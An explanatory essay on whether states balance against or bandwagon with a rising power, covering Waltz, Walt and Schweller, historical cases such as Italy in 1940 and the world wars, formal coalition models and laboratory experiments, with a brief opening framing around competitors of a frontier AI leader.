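# Balancing or Bandwagoning: How States and Firms React to a Rising Power, and to a Frontier AI Leader

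## The question and the terms used to answer it

In international relations, balancing means acting to check a stronger or more threatening power, and bandwagoning means joining it. Political scientists have argued for decades over which is more common when one power pulls ahead. Kenneth Waltz held that states balance against power, Stephen Walt that they balance against threat, and Randall Schweller that many states join the stronger side because they expect to gain by it. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier AI leader is a company or country whose most capable AI systems are ahead of everyone else's. Its competitors, its customers and other governments have to decide whether to work against it or with it.

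Whether states balance or bandwagon matters greatly for foreign policy, as *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) explains. If states balance, a conqueror's gains drive its neighbours to unite against it. Conquest then does not benefit the conqueror, and a great power has little reason to defend distant places, where sending troops may even unite the local states against it. If states bandwagon, each success attracts new followers, and it can make sense to fight for remote territory of little value because losing it would lead to further losses. Schweller uses terms from systems theory to describe balancing as negative feedback, which pushes a disturbed system back towards where it was, and bandwagoning as positive feedback, which carries it further away.

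Scholars have mostly expected states to balance against a rising power, while practitioners have mostly expected them to bandwagon with it. In 1635 the count-duke of Olivares, who ran Spain's government, warned that if Milan, Flanders or Germany fell, the rest of the Spanish monarchy would follow. In 1947 Dean Acheson told the American cabinet that losing Greece to the Russians would affect Turkey, Italy, France and then all of Western Europe. Napoleon expected bandwagoning to work in his favour, and said that his power would fail without new victories.

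Leaders have suffered for misjudging what other states would do. Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, recalls that France went to war with Prussia, a rising power, in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join the French side, but Austria-Hungary stayed neutral. German and Japanese leaders later underestimated the resistance they would meet. Before the First World War, Germany's leaders ignored the possibility that Russia would come to terms with France and then with Britain, as it did in 1892 and 1907, partly because of Germany's own conduct. Japan's leaders wrongly thought their alliance with Germany and Italy would deter the United States from opposing them in the Far East.

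### The basic terms

Both policies are responses to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their agreements. *Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2024), an explainer for a think tank that favours American restraint abroad, uses Poland to show what can happen to a state that cannot defend itself. Neighbouring empires absorbed Poland, and it regained its independence only after the First World War.

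A hegemon is a state so strong that no likely coalition of other states can constrain it. Napoleon's France tried to become the hegemon of Europe. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria defeated it as a counter-hegemonic coalition, an alliance formed to stop a state from becoming a hegemon.

States also differ in what they want. A status-quo state is content with its position, while a revisionist state wants to improve it at others' expense. In the 1930s Britain and France wanted to protect the existing order in the Mediterranean, while Mussolini wanted to turn it into what he called an Italian lake. Schweller further divides revisionist states by how much they want.

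A state can balance internally, by building up its own strength, or externally, by combining with others. During the Cold War, as McCallion describes, the Soviet Union could field more troops in Europe, so the United States sought an advantage in technology, above all in nuclear weapons, and spent more on research when the Soviets approached nuclear parity in the 1970s. Britain balanced externally for centuries, backing one continental coalition after another against Habsburg Spain, Bourbon and Napoleonic France, and Germany. Coalition partners need not like each other. Catholics have allied with Protestants, and capitalists with communists.

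Because balancing is expensive, a state may prefer buck-passing, which means leaving others to check the rising power. Stalin's pact with Hitler in 1939 left Britain and France to face Germany. Schweller uses the same pact to show how hard it is to distinguish buck-passing from bandwagoning. A state that comes to terms with an aggressor to divert the attack elsewhere is both bandwagoning for safety and passing the buck to whoever has to fight.

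Hedging means cooperating with a power while keeping the means to resist it or to turn to its rival. Iran's conduct in 1946 fits this definition, though *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (Walt 1988), which recounts it, does not use the word. The prime minister, Qavam, reached an oil agreement with Moscow but made it conditional on a complete Soviet withdrawal and a parliamentary vote he could expect to lose. In August he invited three members of the communist Tudeh party into his cabinet. Meanwhile, he and the Shah kept asking the American ambassador what concrete help they could count on, and got cautious answers. In October the Shah ordered Qavam to remove the Tudeh ministers, and by the end of the month Washington had announced a sale of military equipment. A researcher might well code Iran's policy as hedging or even bandwagoning in August, but would code it as balancing in November.

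### Three definitions of bandwagoning

Waltz brought the word "bandwagoning" into the theory of alliances in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), crediting it to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. He defined bandwagoning as joining the stronger coalition and balancing as joining the weaker one. To classify a state's choice, a researcher needs to know only how strong each side was.

Walt defined balancing and bandwagoning as responses to threat rather than strength. A state that faces a significant external threat balances if it allies with others against the threat, and bandwagons if it aligns "with the source of danger". How threatening a state looks depends on its power, its proximity, its offensive capability and how others perceive its intentions. Walt later added that a bandwagoning state makes lopsided concessions, accepts a subordinate role and tolerates illegitimate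 acts by its new ally.

The change matters because the strongest side and the most dangerous side are not always the same. Britain, France and Russia together had 27.9% of the world's industrial production in the First World War, against 19.2% for Germany and Austria-Hungary, according to figures Walt takes from the historian Paul Kennedy. So when the United States entered the war in 1917, it joined the coalition that was already stronger on this measure. This is bandwagoning under Waltz's definition but balancing under Walt's, because Germany's aggressive conduct made it the more dangerous side even though it was the weaker one.

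Schweller thinks that Walt's definition describes capitulation. In ordinary speech, people climb on a bandwagon because it is winning, and often they do so gladly. He therefore defines bandwagoning as joining the stronger side in the hope of gain, and treats balancing as a different kind of act, meant to keep what a state already has. A state can bandwagon in this sense without being threatened. Walt's method "stacks the deck", he argues, because a study of threatened states alone leaves out the unthreatened ones that joined an aggressor for a share of the spoils.

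That criticism is sound as a point about counting cases. Walt's narrower definition is still useful, because a government that is thinking of threatening its neighbours wants to know what threatened neighbours do. Schweller's definition is harder to apply because it depends on motive. Researchers have to infer motives from documents and speeches, and a state can have several at once. Schweller himself allows that a lesser aggressor may take its share of the conquests partly to grow strong enough to resist the greater one later. And if the definition includes the hope of gain, then bandwagoners hope for gain by definition, and researchers cannot present that as a finding. They can test how often states join the stronger side when no one is threatening them, and whether the states that do so are the dissatisfied ones.

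### Italy in 1940, coded three ways

On 10 June 1940, with the French army close to collapse, Mussolini declared war on France and Britain.

Under Waltz's definition, Italy's decision to join Germany was bandwagoning if strength is measured at the time of the decision. Germany was winning, and Mussolini believed he was joining the stronger side. But if strength is measured by the coalitions that eventually fought the war, Italy joined the weaker side. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1, and Schweller remarks that Italy was ruined because it was on the weaker side once the Americans were in. In a data set that records total wartime resources, Italy would therefore appear to be balancing, although no one in Rome intended that.

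Read strictly, Walt's definition excludes Italy's attack on France, because fear of Germany was not Italy's main reason for attacking and Italy was therefore not responding to a significant external threat from its new ally. Yet Walt, in a 1985 article that Schweller quotes, lists Mussolini's declaration of war as an example of bandwagoning to share the spoils. Schweller takes this as evidence that Walt recognized the motive but then left it out because his theory covers only responses to threats.

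Under Schweller's own definition, Italy clearly bandwagoned for profit, because it was a dissatisfied state that joined the likely winner to gain territory.

The choice of definition can change how common balancing appears to be. Suppose, as an invented example, that a historian collects ten alignments: six threatened states that balanced, one threatened state that gave in, and three unthreatened states that, like Italy, joined the winner for gain. Walt's definition, strictly read, covers only the seven threatened states, 86% of which balanced. If all ten states count, the figure is 60%.

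Scholars disagree about Japan as well as Italy. Japan joined Germany and Italy in the Tripartite Pact later in 1940, and Akaneya, in *Bandwagoning or Balancing?*, describes two opposed schools, one of which treats the pact as a typical example of bandwagoning. Researchers also disagree about what an alliance is. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, finds more than 30 definitions. Some scholars count only written treaties of mutual defence, while Walt also counts informal security cooperation. As a result, some experts can call the United States and India natural allies while others judge India no closer to the United States than Russia or China is. Any claim that states "usually" balance therefore depends on which states a researcher includes and what they count as taking a side.

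### Balancing and balances

People often confuse the claim that individual states try to check a power that is becoming stronger than the rest with the claim that no state ends up dominating the system. The first is about behaviour and the second is about outcomes, and they need separate evidence because either can be true without the other.

The wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon supply an example of each. In the Dutch War of 1672–79, Louis's enemies combined against him, but he was still able to dictate the peace, so their balancing did not produce a balance. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Spain all tried at some point to come to terms with Napoleon and profit by it. In Schweller's account, the coalition that finally beat him would never have formed if he had not kept attacking his own allies and neutral states. By February 1814 the coalition's forces were double those of France. Several of the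 states that restored Europe's balance had first tried to bandwagon.

Until the end of the eighteenth century, most European writers treated the balance of power as advice, according to the political scientist Daniel Nexon, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva: a prudent ruler ought to balance, but might fail to. The idea that balances form naturally was then a minority view, and is now part of Waltz's theory. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) proposes distinguishing between balance-of-power theory proper, theories of how an even spread of power comes about, and theories of why states balance. Someone can accept a theory of why states balance without believing that systems tend towards balance.

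Waltz claimed to explain only outcomes, not how individual states behave. He thought that states often act foolishly, that the system punishes them for it, and that balances form whether or not anyone wants them. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, doubts that outcomes and behavior can be separated so cleanly. Great powers largely determine outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict what they will do is unlikely to predict the results. This objection matters for forecasting, because knowing that a balance will eventually form does not tell a rising power which states to fear or how long it has before they act.

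To count as a predictor, a theory has to let someone say in advance which states will join each side, and roughly when. A theory's defenders can most easily explain away failures of timing. Robert Kaufman argued that Walt's balance-of-threat theory fails a case it ought to pass, because the democracies were slow to balance against Hitler even though he gave ample warning of his aims. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were unclear before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds the reply convincing, and it may be right. But if a scholar dates a threat from when others began to resist it, no delay can count against the theory. Scholars therefore have to measure threat using evidence available before the response, and the same goes for strength in Waltz's theory and ambition in Schweller's.

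## Waltz's argument that states balance against power

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz assumes that states are the main actors in world politics, that they live in anarchy, and that each wants at least to survive. Some want much more, even to rule the world, but a state has to survive before it can pursue any other aim. (Schweller objects that this describes satisfied states better than ambitious ones.) Waltz infers from these few premises that balances of power will form repeatedly.

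Under anarchy, each state has to provide for its own safety, a condition Waltz calls self-help. A much stronger state is therefore a danger whatever its present intentions, because intentions can change. Waltz applied this reasoning to the United States in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He argued that even if a dominant power behaves with restraint, weaker states will worry about what it may do later.

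Suppose that two coalitions have strengths of 50 and 40, and that a secondary state with a strength of 15 can join either. If it joins the stronger side, that side leads by 65 to 40 and will probably win, leaving nobody to protect the newcomer from its own allies. If it joins the weaker side, that side leads by 55 to 50. Waltz argues that the state is safer on the weaker side, because the stronger side is the one that threatens it, and also more valued, because its partners need it more. He adds that the weaker coalition must become strong enough to deter its enemies. A state with a strength of 3 would leave its partners at 43 against 50, so it has much less reason to balance. Even for larger states, the reasoning is not a strict proof. The political scientist Robert Powell reports that scholars who have tried to formalize the claim that anarchy leads to balancing have found it "at best,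 seriously incomplete".

Waltz knew that people often join the winner, and he used party conventions to explain why states should behave differently. While a party's leadership contest is open, the trailing candidates may combine to stop the front-runner. Once someone is clearly going to win, most of them declare their support. This is sensible because they can share in the party's success and losing does not endanger them. A state that loses to a hegemon, however, may lose its territory or independence.

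By the same logic, states should bandwagon when they expect the winner to share its gains and leave them secure. Waltz described something close to this in Europe after the Cold War. He wrote that balancing is "not inevitable" because a hegemonic power may suppress it. He quoted a European diplomat who could accept American leadership but not that of another European state, and he agreed that a distant hegemon is better than a neighboring one.

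### States compared with firms

Waltz thought governments could come to balance without reasoning their way to it, and he compared them with firms in a market. Managers may not know why their methods work, but firms with bad methods lose money and close, and others copy the firms that prosper. Similarly, states that neglect their security decline, and the rest imitate the successful ones, so prudent policies spread.

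*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) traces this analogy to a debate among economists around 1950. Evidence had accumulated that managers did not calculate profits as textbook theory required. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman replied that markets favour profitable firms whether or not anyone calculates. Enke compared successful entrepreneurs to houseflies that happen to be inside a warm house on a cold night, while equally clever flies die outside. Waltz's book cites none of the three, but Rendall finds their influence unmistakable.

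Selection of this kind requires states to be eliminated often, and few are. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all dropped out of great-power competition and survived, while some stronger states collapsed. When states fall, location can matter more than policy. Germany conquered Belgium and Norway in the Second World War but not Switzerland or Sweden, and John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, doubts that the survivors' diplomacy had been so much better.

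Waltz answered that big firms in a concentrated market, like states, seldom go bankrupt, but their fortunes rise and fall, and the fittest are more likely to reach the top and stay there. Rendall accepts this but argues that the policies that take a state to the top may not be the ones that keep it safe. Napoleon and Bismarck did not maximize their countries' chances of survival, yet each made his country the dominant actor in Europe for a time. If competition favours states that behave as if they wanted influence, the market analogy supports expecting ambitious powers at least as much as careful balancers.

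Mearsheimer argues that if states often behave foolishly, as Waltz allows, the world will be more competitive than the one Waltz described. Mearsheimer thinks Waltz's theory is most useful as an account of how states should act, not how they do act.

### A forecast without a date

Waltz predicts that states will keep balancing against concentrated power and will eventually restore a balance that has broken down. He does not predict which states will ally with each other, or how soon. He writes that structures "shape and shove" governments without determining what they do. Explaining a particular government's response, including why domestic politics may delay it, requires a different kind of theory.

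In 2000, Waltz argued that the United States could not remain the only great power, because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad and other states fear them even when they behave well. He expected the balance to be restored by one or more of several candidates, which were the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and, in the more distant future, Russia. He thought balancing was slow because the end of the Cold War, unlike the ends of earlier great wars, had not left enough great powers to build a new balance. He still expected the new balance to come "in the blink of an eye" by historical standards. William Wohlforth, another political scientist, agreed that a balance would return but expected it to take a long time.

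No single case can refute a forecast that a balance of power will eventually return. If no balance has formed, the forecast's defenders can say that it needs more time or that the hegemon is suppressing it. The absence of a balance can count against the forecast only if the forecast includes a rate. Suppose one scholar thinks that a balance has a 50% chance of returning in any given decade, and another puts the chance at 5%. Three decades without a balance would have a probability of 12.5% under the higher figure and about 86% under the lower one, so the evidence would favour the lower figure by nearly seven to one.

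Researchers can still test a tendency across many cases if they choose the cases without regard to outcome. Waltz's examples do not meet that condition. He cites the reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, who all sought dominance in Europe and failed, so his list leaves out any hegemon that succeeded.

Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, judged Waltz's claim about balancing by a standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Under this standard, scholars may amend a theory to cope with contrary evidence, but the amendments should lead to new knowledge and not merely protect the theory. Vasquez took the growing number of amendments to Waltz's claim as a sign of degeneration. Waltz (1997) replied in *Evaluating Theories*, where he rejected the demand for prediction. He argued that the ultimate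 test of a theory is whether it explains, and that observed facts cannot simply falsify it because facts and theories depend on each other. Waltz is right that one failed prediction seldom settles a theory's fate, but an explanation that comes after the event cannot help a government that faces or leads a rising power.

### Who pays to stop a hegemon

Even if every state wants a hegemon stopped, each may want the others to do it, because whoever checks the rising power also protects the states that contributed nothing. Suppose that stopping it is worth 10 to each of four states. If doing so costs 16, the four should act together, since the benefit to them totals 40. But none will pay 16 alone to get 10, and under anarchy nobody can enforce an agreement to share the cost. If it costs 6, any of them would gain by acting alone, but each would still prefer that another did so. A state that waits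 then risks that nobody else will act in time.

A state may wait to save money, and also because it hopes the others will exhaust one another while it keeps its strength.

Waltz recognized that buck-passing could delay a balance when there are three or more great powers. He also described the opposite danger, that a state may follow a reckless ally into war because its own security depends on that ally. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder 1990) calls this chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together, who all go over a cliff if one falls. Waltz thought that chain-ganging had led to the First World War and buck-passing to the Second. Neither should happen in a world of two superpowers, because each can survive without its small allies and has no third great power to leave the balancing to.

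A theory that allows for both dangers cannot predict which one a government will face. To make that prediction, Christensen and Snyder use an idea from Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself leave others less secure. They argue that whether states commit early or wait depends on whether leaders believe that attack or defence has the advantage. If attack looks easy, an ally could collapse within weeks and late help would be useless, so states commit themselves in advance and fight at once. If defence looks strong, the ally can probably hold out alone, and even a victorious aggressor will be exhausted, so waiting seems safe. They make this claim for a checkerboard Europe, where a state's neighbour tends to be its enemy and its enemy's neighbour its friend.

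### Before 1914

European wars before 1914 had often been short. Generals favoured the offensive, and civilians barely controlled them. Germany's Schlieffen Plan called for defeating France quickly and then fighting Russia. Because the plan left German forces weak in the east at the start of a war, Germany depended more on Austria-Hungary and had to run risks to keep it strong.

France gave Russia only lukewarm support in a crisis over Bosnia in 1909. After a confrontation with Germany over Morocco in 1911, French leaders thought war almost inevitable, and they feared losing Russian help more than being drawn into a Balkan quarrel. In 1912 Russian officials, looking for an excuse for their caution, repeatedly tried to get Raymond Poincaré to say that France would not support them in a war over Serbia. He told their ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. The French also offered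 to pay for railways that would speed up a Russian attack on East Prussia.

Russia's behaviour counts against the simpler explanation that states balance when they expect to be the next victim and pass the buck when they do not. As late as 1910, the Russian general staff thought Germany would strike mainly at Russia if war broke out over the Balkans, yet it resisted a closer commitment to France. Soon afterwards it concluded Germany would almost certainly attack France first, and it tightened the alliance because a quick French defeat would leave Germany free to turn east. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilized. Germany moved two corps from the west, which may have helped France slightly at the battle of the Marne. Germany also destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

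Britain, protected by the Channel and its fleet, committed itself least. It planned to send about four divisions at first and to rely on French and Russian troops. It did not decisively abandon this approach until 1916, when France was near exhaustion and Russia seemed likely to drop out of the war. Christensen and Snyder can explain why states' commitments differed within a single crisis. Their amendment does more than excuse a failure of Waltz's theory, because evidence from Russia or Britain could have contradicted it.

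### Before 1939

After the trench warfare of 1914–18, most leaders believed that defence had the advantage. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out against Germany for a long time without his help, and said in March 1939 that the democracies were stronger than Germany economically and militarily. At the end of that year his position closely resembled Russia's at the end of 1913. Germany was likely to fight France first, and Russia stood to gain from two or three years' delay. Yet the tsar's government had joined the fight at once, while Stalin waited. When France collapsed in 1940, he complained to his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?"

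France declared war on Germany in 1939, when its chances were poor, after refusing to fight a year earlier, when they were good. In September 1938 Hitler would have needed most of his army to overcome Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions and its frontier fortifications, which would have given France a seven-to-one advantage in the west. A year later the Czechoslovak army was gone, Germany had 35 divisions available in the west instead of 8, and its fortified line there had 11,283 bunkers instead of 517. France fought anyway because Britain had changed its policy. The British had offered no help in 1938, but in 1939 they guaranteed Poland and began to enlarge their army, so French leaders could hope to pass part of the burden of defending France to Britain.

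Christensen and Snyder also report French evidence that is a problem for their own argument. During the crisis of 1938, General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on the German line would be a slow and bloody campaign, like the Somme, but he told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint attack would surely succeed. Gamelin fitted his estimate to his audience, which suggests that the wish to pass the buck shaped claims about defence, rather than the reverse. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart likewise decided first that Britain should limit its commitment, and only later argued that defence was strong enough to make this safe.

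Christensen and Snyder answer that, beneath the manipulation, French leaders really did believe that France and Britain together could hold Germany as they had before. Other explanations fit less well. Paris and Moscow distrusted each other's ideology, but republican France and autocratic Russia had still formed a tight alliance before 1914. Fear of casualties does not explain why France joined in guaranteeing Poland when it could have hoped that Hitler would go east, or why Stalin, who was not troubled by bloodshed, passed the buck.

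Air defence complicates their rule. At Munich, Chamberlain feared that Germany would bomb British cities. He then shifted spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he believed a German air attack would probably fail. This confidence in defence made it easier to balance against Germany, because he could guarantee Poland with less fear. A well-defended state has less need to help its allies but also runs less risk in doing so, and one cannot tell from beliefs about attack and defence alone which effect will be larger.

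Before both world wars, leaders were almost exactly wrong about whether attack or defence was easier. In 1914 they trusted in attack although defence was strong, and in the late 1930s they trusted in defence although attack had become much easier. An analyst who looked only at the weapons would have predicted buck-passing before the First World War and tight alliances before the Second. Forecasters therefore need evidence of what leaders believe. Gamelin's briefings show the danger of taking leaders' statements at face value, and war plans and troop movements are useful evidence because they are harder to fake.

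Faith in defence helps an aggressor in some cases but not in others. In the late 1880s each of Germany's opponents looked too well defended to conquer, and Germany attacked none of them. In the late 1930s the states that wanted to keep the existing order had more faith in defence than Hitler did, so they held back while he took isolated victims one at a time. By 1941, 40% of Germany's steel production came from outside its 1937 borders.

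## Formal models and controlled experiments

Waltz argued that a secondary state is safer in the weaker coalition. A small calculation shows what that argument depends on.

### Three powers with strengths 4, 3 and 2

In an illustrative example, powers A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2. A and B are about to fight, and C must join one of them. The winners split all of the loser's strength in proportion to their own.

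Suppose that A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, and that the winners divide the total in proportion to their strengths. If C joins A, they have 6 against B's 3 and win two times in three. C gets a third of the total if they win, so its expected share is 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9. If C joins B, they have 5 against A's 4 and win five times in nine. C gets two-fifths of the total if they win, so its expected share is 5/9 × 2/5, which is also 2/9. C is more likely to win with the stronger partner but gets a smaller share if it does, and the two effects cancel out.

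In war, strength may count for more than that. If the odds of winning rise with the square of strength, a side twice as strong as its enemy is four times as likely to win as its enemy. A and C together then win 80% of the time, and C expects about 0.27 of the total. B and C together win 61% of the time, and C expects about 0.24, so C should bandwagon and join A.

But A may not stop at beating B. Suppose the two winners then fight a second war under the same rule, and the victor takes everything. C would beat A one time in five and B four times in thirteen. Its overall chance of success falls to about 0.16 if it first joins A and 0.19 if it first joins B, so it should now balance by joining B.

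| What C expects, as a share of the total | Joining A | Joining B |
|---|---|---|
| Odds proportional to strength, one war | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Odds rise with the square of strength, one war | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Odds rise with the square of strength, then a second war | 0.16 | 0.19 |

C's choice depends on returns to scale, meaning how much added strength improves a side's odds, and on whether the leader can be trusted to stop. Stronger returns do not always favour bandwagoning. If the odds rise with more than about the seventh power of strength, the larger side nearly always wins. C then does better by joining B, even if there is only one war, because either coalition it joins would almost certainly win and B would leave it a larger share.

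### Powell's model and the option of waiting

In the illustration, C had to choose a side, but real states can often stay out. Robert Powell, in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), lists three ways to respond to a threat. A state can shift its own resources into defence, bargain with the threatening state, or ally with others. His model of alignment deals with alliances. One of three states may attack another, and the remaining state can join the attacker, join the victim or wait. States that fight suffer losses, and the defeated are eliminated. The survivors then bargain over what is left, and each can go back to war if it dislikes the terms. A state choosing a partner therefore has to consider how strong that partner will be when they bargain afterwards.

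Powell found no general tendency to balance. The third state often waits or bandwagons, and balances only under narrower conditions. As in the illustration, its choice depends largely on returns to scale. If combining forces adds little to a coalition's chances, the state has little reason to risk the losses of war, but if it adds a lot, joining the stronger side becomes attractive.

Waiting can benefit a third power because the other two suffer the losses of the fighting and one of them is eliminated. Whether it does depends on what the victor gains. In the illustration, suppose that the odds rise with the square of strength and a second war follows. If C stays out and the victor absorbs the loser's strength, C faces an opponent of strength 7 and its prospects are only 0.08. If conquest adds nothing to the victor's strength, C's prospects are 0.24, better than it could get by joining either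 side. A bystander should therefore worry most about a rising power that can turn its conquests into further strength.

Poulshock (2019), in *The Foundations of Political Realism*, reaches a similar view of waiting using a different model. In it, power flows between agents, who can use it to strengthen or damage each other. Three equal agents can form 18 distinct patterns of friendship and hostility. Each agent most prefers the pattern in which the other two attack each other and leave it alone, and least prefers those in which it is attacked, sometimes by two allies. This is weak support for any claim about states, since Poulshock chose the model's parameters because they seemed to produce the desired behaviour, and his agents do not anticipate one another's countermoves.

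Waiting went badly for Mark Antony. He shared power in Rome with Octavian and Lepidus, the weakest of the three, and did not intervene when Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC. Octavian then turned on Antony and defeated him.

### Allies who may fight each other later

The Roman case comes from *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025), which models three rulers sharing power after a coup or revolution. As in the illustration, an attacker of strength *a* beats a defender of strength *d* with probability a^α / (a^α + d^α), where α measures how decisive strength is. In peace, each ruler's share of the benefits equals their share of power. If α is 1, every ruler is indifferent between peace and fighting in any coalition. At any other value, two surviving rulers will fight each other, so once fighting starts, one ruler ends up with everything.

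An earlier model by Daron Acemoglu, Georgi Egorov and Konstantin Sonin covers the extreme case in which the larger side always wins. They found that distrust can keep the peace. Take three rulers, none of them stronger than the other two combined. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. Distrust can also protect a leader. With four rulers of strengths 20, 11, 7 and 3, the three smaller ones have 21 between them and could overthrow the largest. But the two weakest will not join this counter-hegemonic coalition, because they have only 10 between them and the ruler with 11 could eliminate them once the largest was gone.

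When the outcome of a fight is uncertain, as in Polborn and Polborn's version, a coalition can form even though its members know they will turn on each other. For exponents above 1, a pact between the two weaker rulers can threaten peace, and so can a pact between the two stronger ones. The strongest and the weakest combine only when both of those other pacts would also be worthwhile. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2 and the exponent is 1.5, A and B both gain by removing C first. A's expected share rises from 0.44 to 0.53, and B's from 0.33 to 0.34. The second power may therefore prefer to join the leader against the third, whereas the debate over balancing and bandwagoning tends to assume that the weak decide how to treat the strong.

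Polborn and Polborn also let one ruler attack without agreeing a coalition beforehand, which can push another into a war it did not want. With an exponent of 5, C much prefers peace, which gives it 0.22. But if B attacks A, C can expect 0.09 by joining B and 0.05 by waiting, because it would probably have to face A alone later. So C joins, as B expected, and B's prospects double to 0.67. Polborn and Polborn suggest that the First World War might have begun this way, with Serbia and Austria starting a fight that Russia and Germany were not keen to begin but would join. They do not claim to have modelled interstate war, though, and the rulers in their model cannot buy each other off, whereas governments often do.

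Rivalry between allies also affects how hard they fight. *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, by Niou and Zeigler, presents a model in which each player divides its resources between production and arms, and the victors take whatever the losers have not spent on fighting. Without alliances, three players each put 2/9 of the system's total resources into arms, so they spend two-thirds of the total on fighting and each expects to end up with 1/9. Allies normally leave some of the fighting to each other, but allies who expect to quarrel after the victory arm themselves more heavily, which makes the victory more likely. In that case, the weaker ally spends a larger proportion of its resources than the stronger one. This reverses the economist Mancur Olson's well-known result that small members of a group exploit the large ones.

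Niou and Zeigler conclude that it is generally better to bandwagon with friends and to balance with enemies. Joining the stronger side is a good choice when a friend leads it, while two rivals can form an effective coalition against a common danger. Niou and Zeigler cite the Arab monarchies of the Gulf, which financed Saddam Hussein's war against Iran from 1980 although Iraq had long claimed territory in the Gulf. As a precaution, the monarchies allied with each other and moved closer to the United States. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990.

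### Doubt about what the rising power will do

All these models assume that everyone knows how strong the others are. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security* (2017), drop that assumption and ask when a state will act against a threat that has not yet materialized. They argue that all balancing results from commitment problems, which arise when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise it may later benefit from breaking.

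Savic and Shirkey start from the premise that balancing hurts both sides. The balancer has to buy arms or make concessions to old rivals, and its target becomes less secure. Both would prefer a bargain in which the rising state makes a limited gain and then stops. But an aggressive state and a harmless one have the same incentive to promise restraint, so others learn little from the promise. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose office. Their example is Iran, which would find it hard to commit credibly to never building a nuclear weapon once it had the means. Iran and six other powers reached an agreement in 2015, but the United States withdrew three years later, so Iran was not the only side that had difficulty making promises last.

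If this is right, states balance because they fear how another state will use its power, not because of its power alone, which is closer to Walt's view than to Waltz's. Yet Savic and Shirkey also find that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes potential balancers more difficulty than uncertainty about its intentions, the usual focus of scholars. The two findings are compatible, because a government that cannot rely on another's good intentions lasting still has to decide how much to spend and when, so it needs to know how strong the other state is.

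They also find that states are more likely to put off balancing than to pass the buck. A state that delays expects to balance later, whereas a buck-passer hopes it will never have to. This finding challenges Christensen and Snyder's account of the 1930s, but evidence to settle the matter is hard to get because a government following either strategy would have done very little in 1938. Historians would need to find out whether a given government was preparing to act later.

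Acting early is also risky, because an alliance that shifts the balance of power quickly gives its target a reason to attack before the shift is complete. In the formal model of *Alliances Commitment Problems War* (2021), allies are often better off limiting the military benefits of their alliance or phasing them in slowly. In the paper's supporting case, the entry of a united Germany into NATO in 1990, limits on NATO troop numbers and a timetable for withdrawing Soviet troops helped win Moscow's consent. A slow or partial response to a rising power may therefore be deliberate, in which case coding it as a failure to balance would be a mistake.

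### Coalitions in the laboratory

Sociologists were studying coalitions among three unequal players well before Waltz wrote. In 1956, Theodore Caplow proposed that people choose partners in order to control others. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, B wants to join C, because it would then dominate C as the stronger partner and A through their combined strength. C would be subordinate to either partner, so it has no reason to prefer one. Caplow therefore expected C to join either A or B, and did not expect A and B to combine.

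William Gamson made a sharper prediction in 1961 by assuming that people expect to share a prize in proportion to what each brings to the coalition. Each player then prefers the smallest coalition that can win, because their own contribution makes up more of the total. C would get two-fifths of the prize with B but only a third with A, and B would get three-fifths with C but only three-sevenths with A. B and C should therefore choose each other and leave out A, the strongest player.

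Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had already run the experiment in 1957, with groups of three students playing a simple board game. Each player was assigned a weight, and at each throw of a die all three advanced by the number thrown multiplied by their weight, so the heaviest player was sure to win unless the other two joined forces. Players could form a coalition at any time by agreeing how to divide a prize of 100 points. In the games with weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker players combined about two-thirds of the time. When one player's weight exceeded the other two combined, players formed no coalition in most games.

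The rules of the game favoured balancing, which makes this result weaker evidence for it. The larger side always won, so C gave up no safety by choosing the weaker partner, and nobody could attack a partner afterwards. Harold Kelley and John Arrowood objected in 1960 that the weights were also misleading, because any two players could beat the third and A was therefore no stronger than C. In a simpler game played many times, the preference for excluding A weakened as players gained experience. Some of the apparent balancing probably came from players misjudging who was powerful.

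Changxia Ke, Kai Konrad and Florian Morath, in *Brothers in Arms* (2013), tested what happens when allies may have to fight each other over the prize. Participants spent money to improve their side's chance of winning. Allies free-rode on each other far less than a theory of selfish players predicts, and the prospect of a later fight between them did not discourage spending against the common enemy. Their solidarity could disappear quickly once that enemy was gone. These results fit Niou and Zeigler's claim that rivals can be effective allies, and they suggest that a coalition can fight a common enemy even when its members fear a later war with each other.

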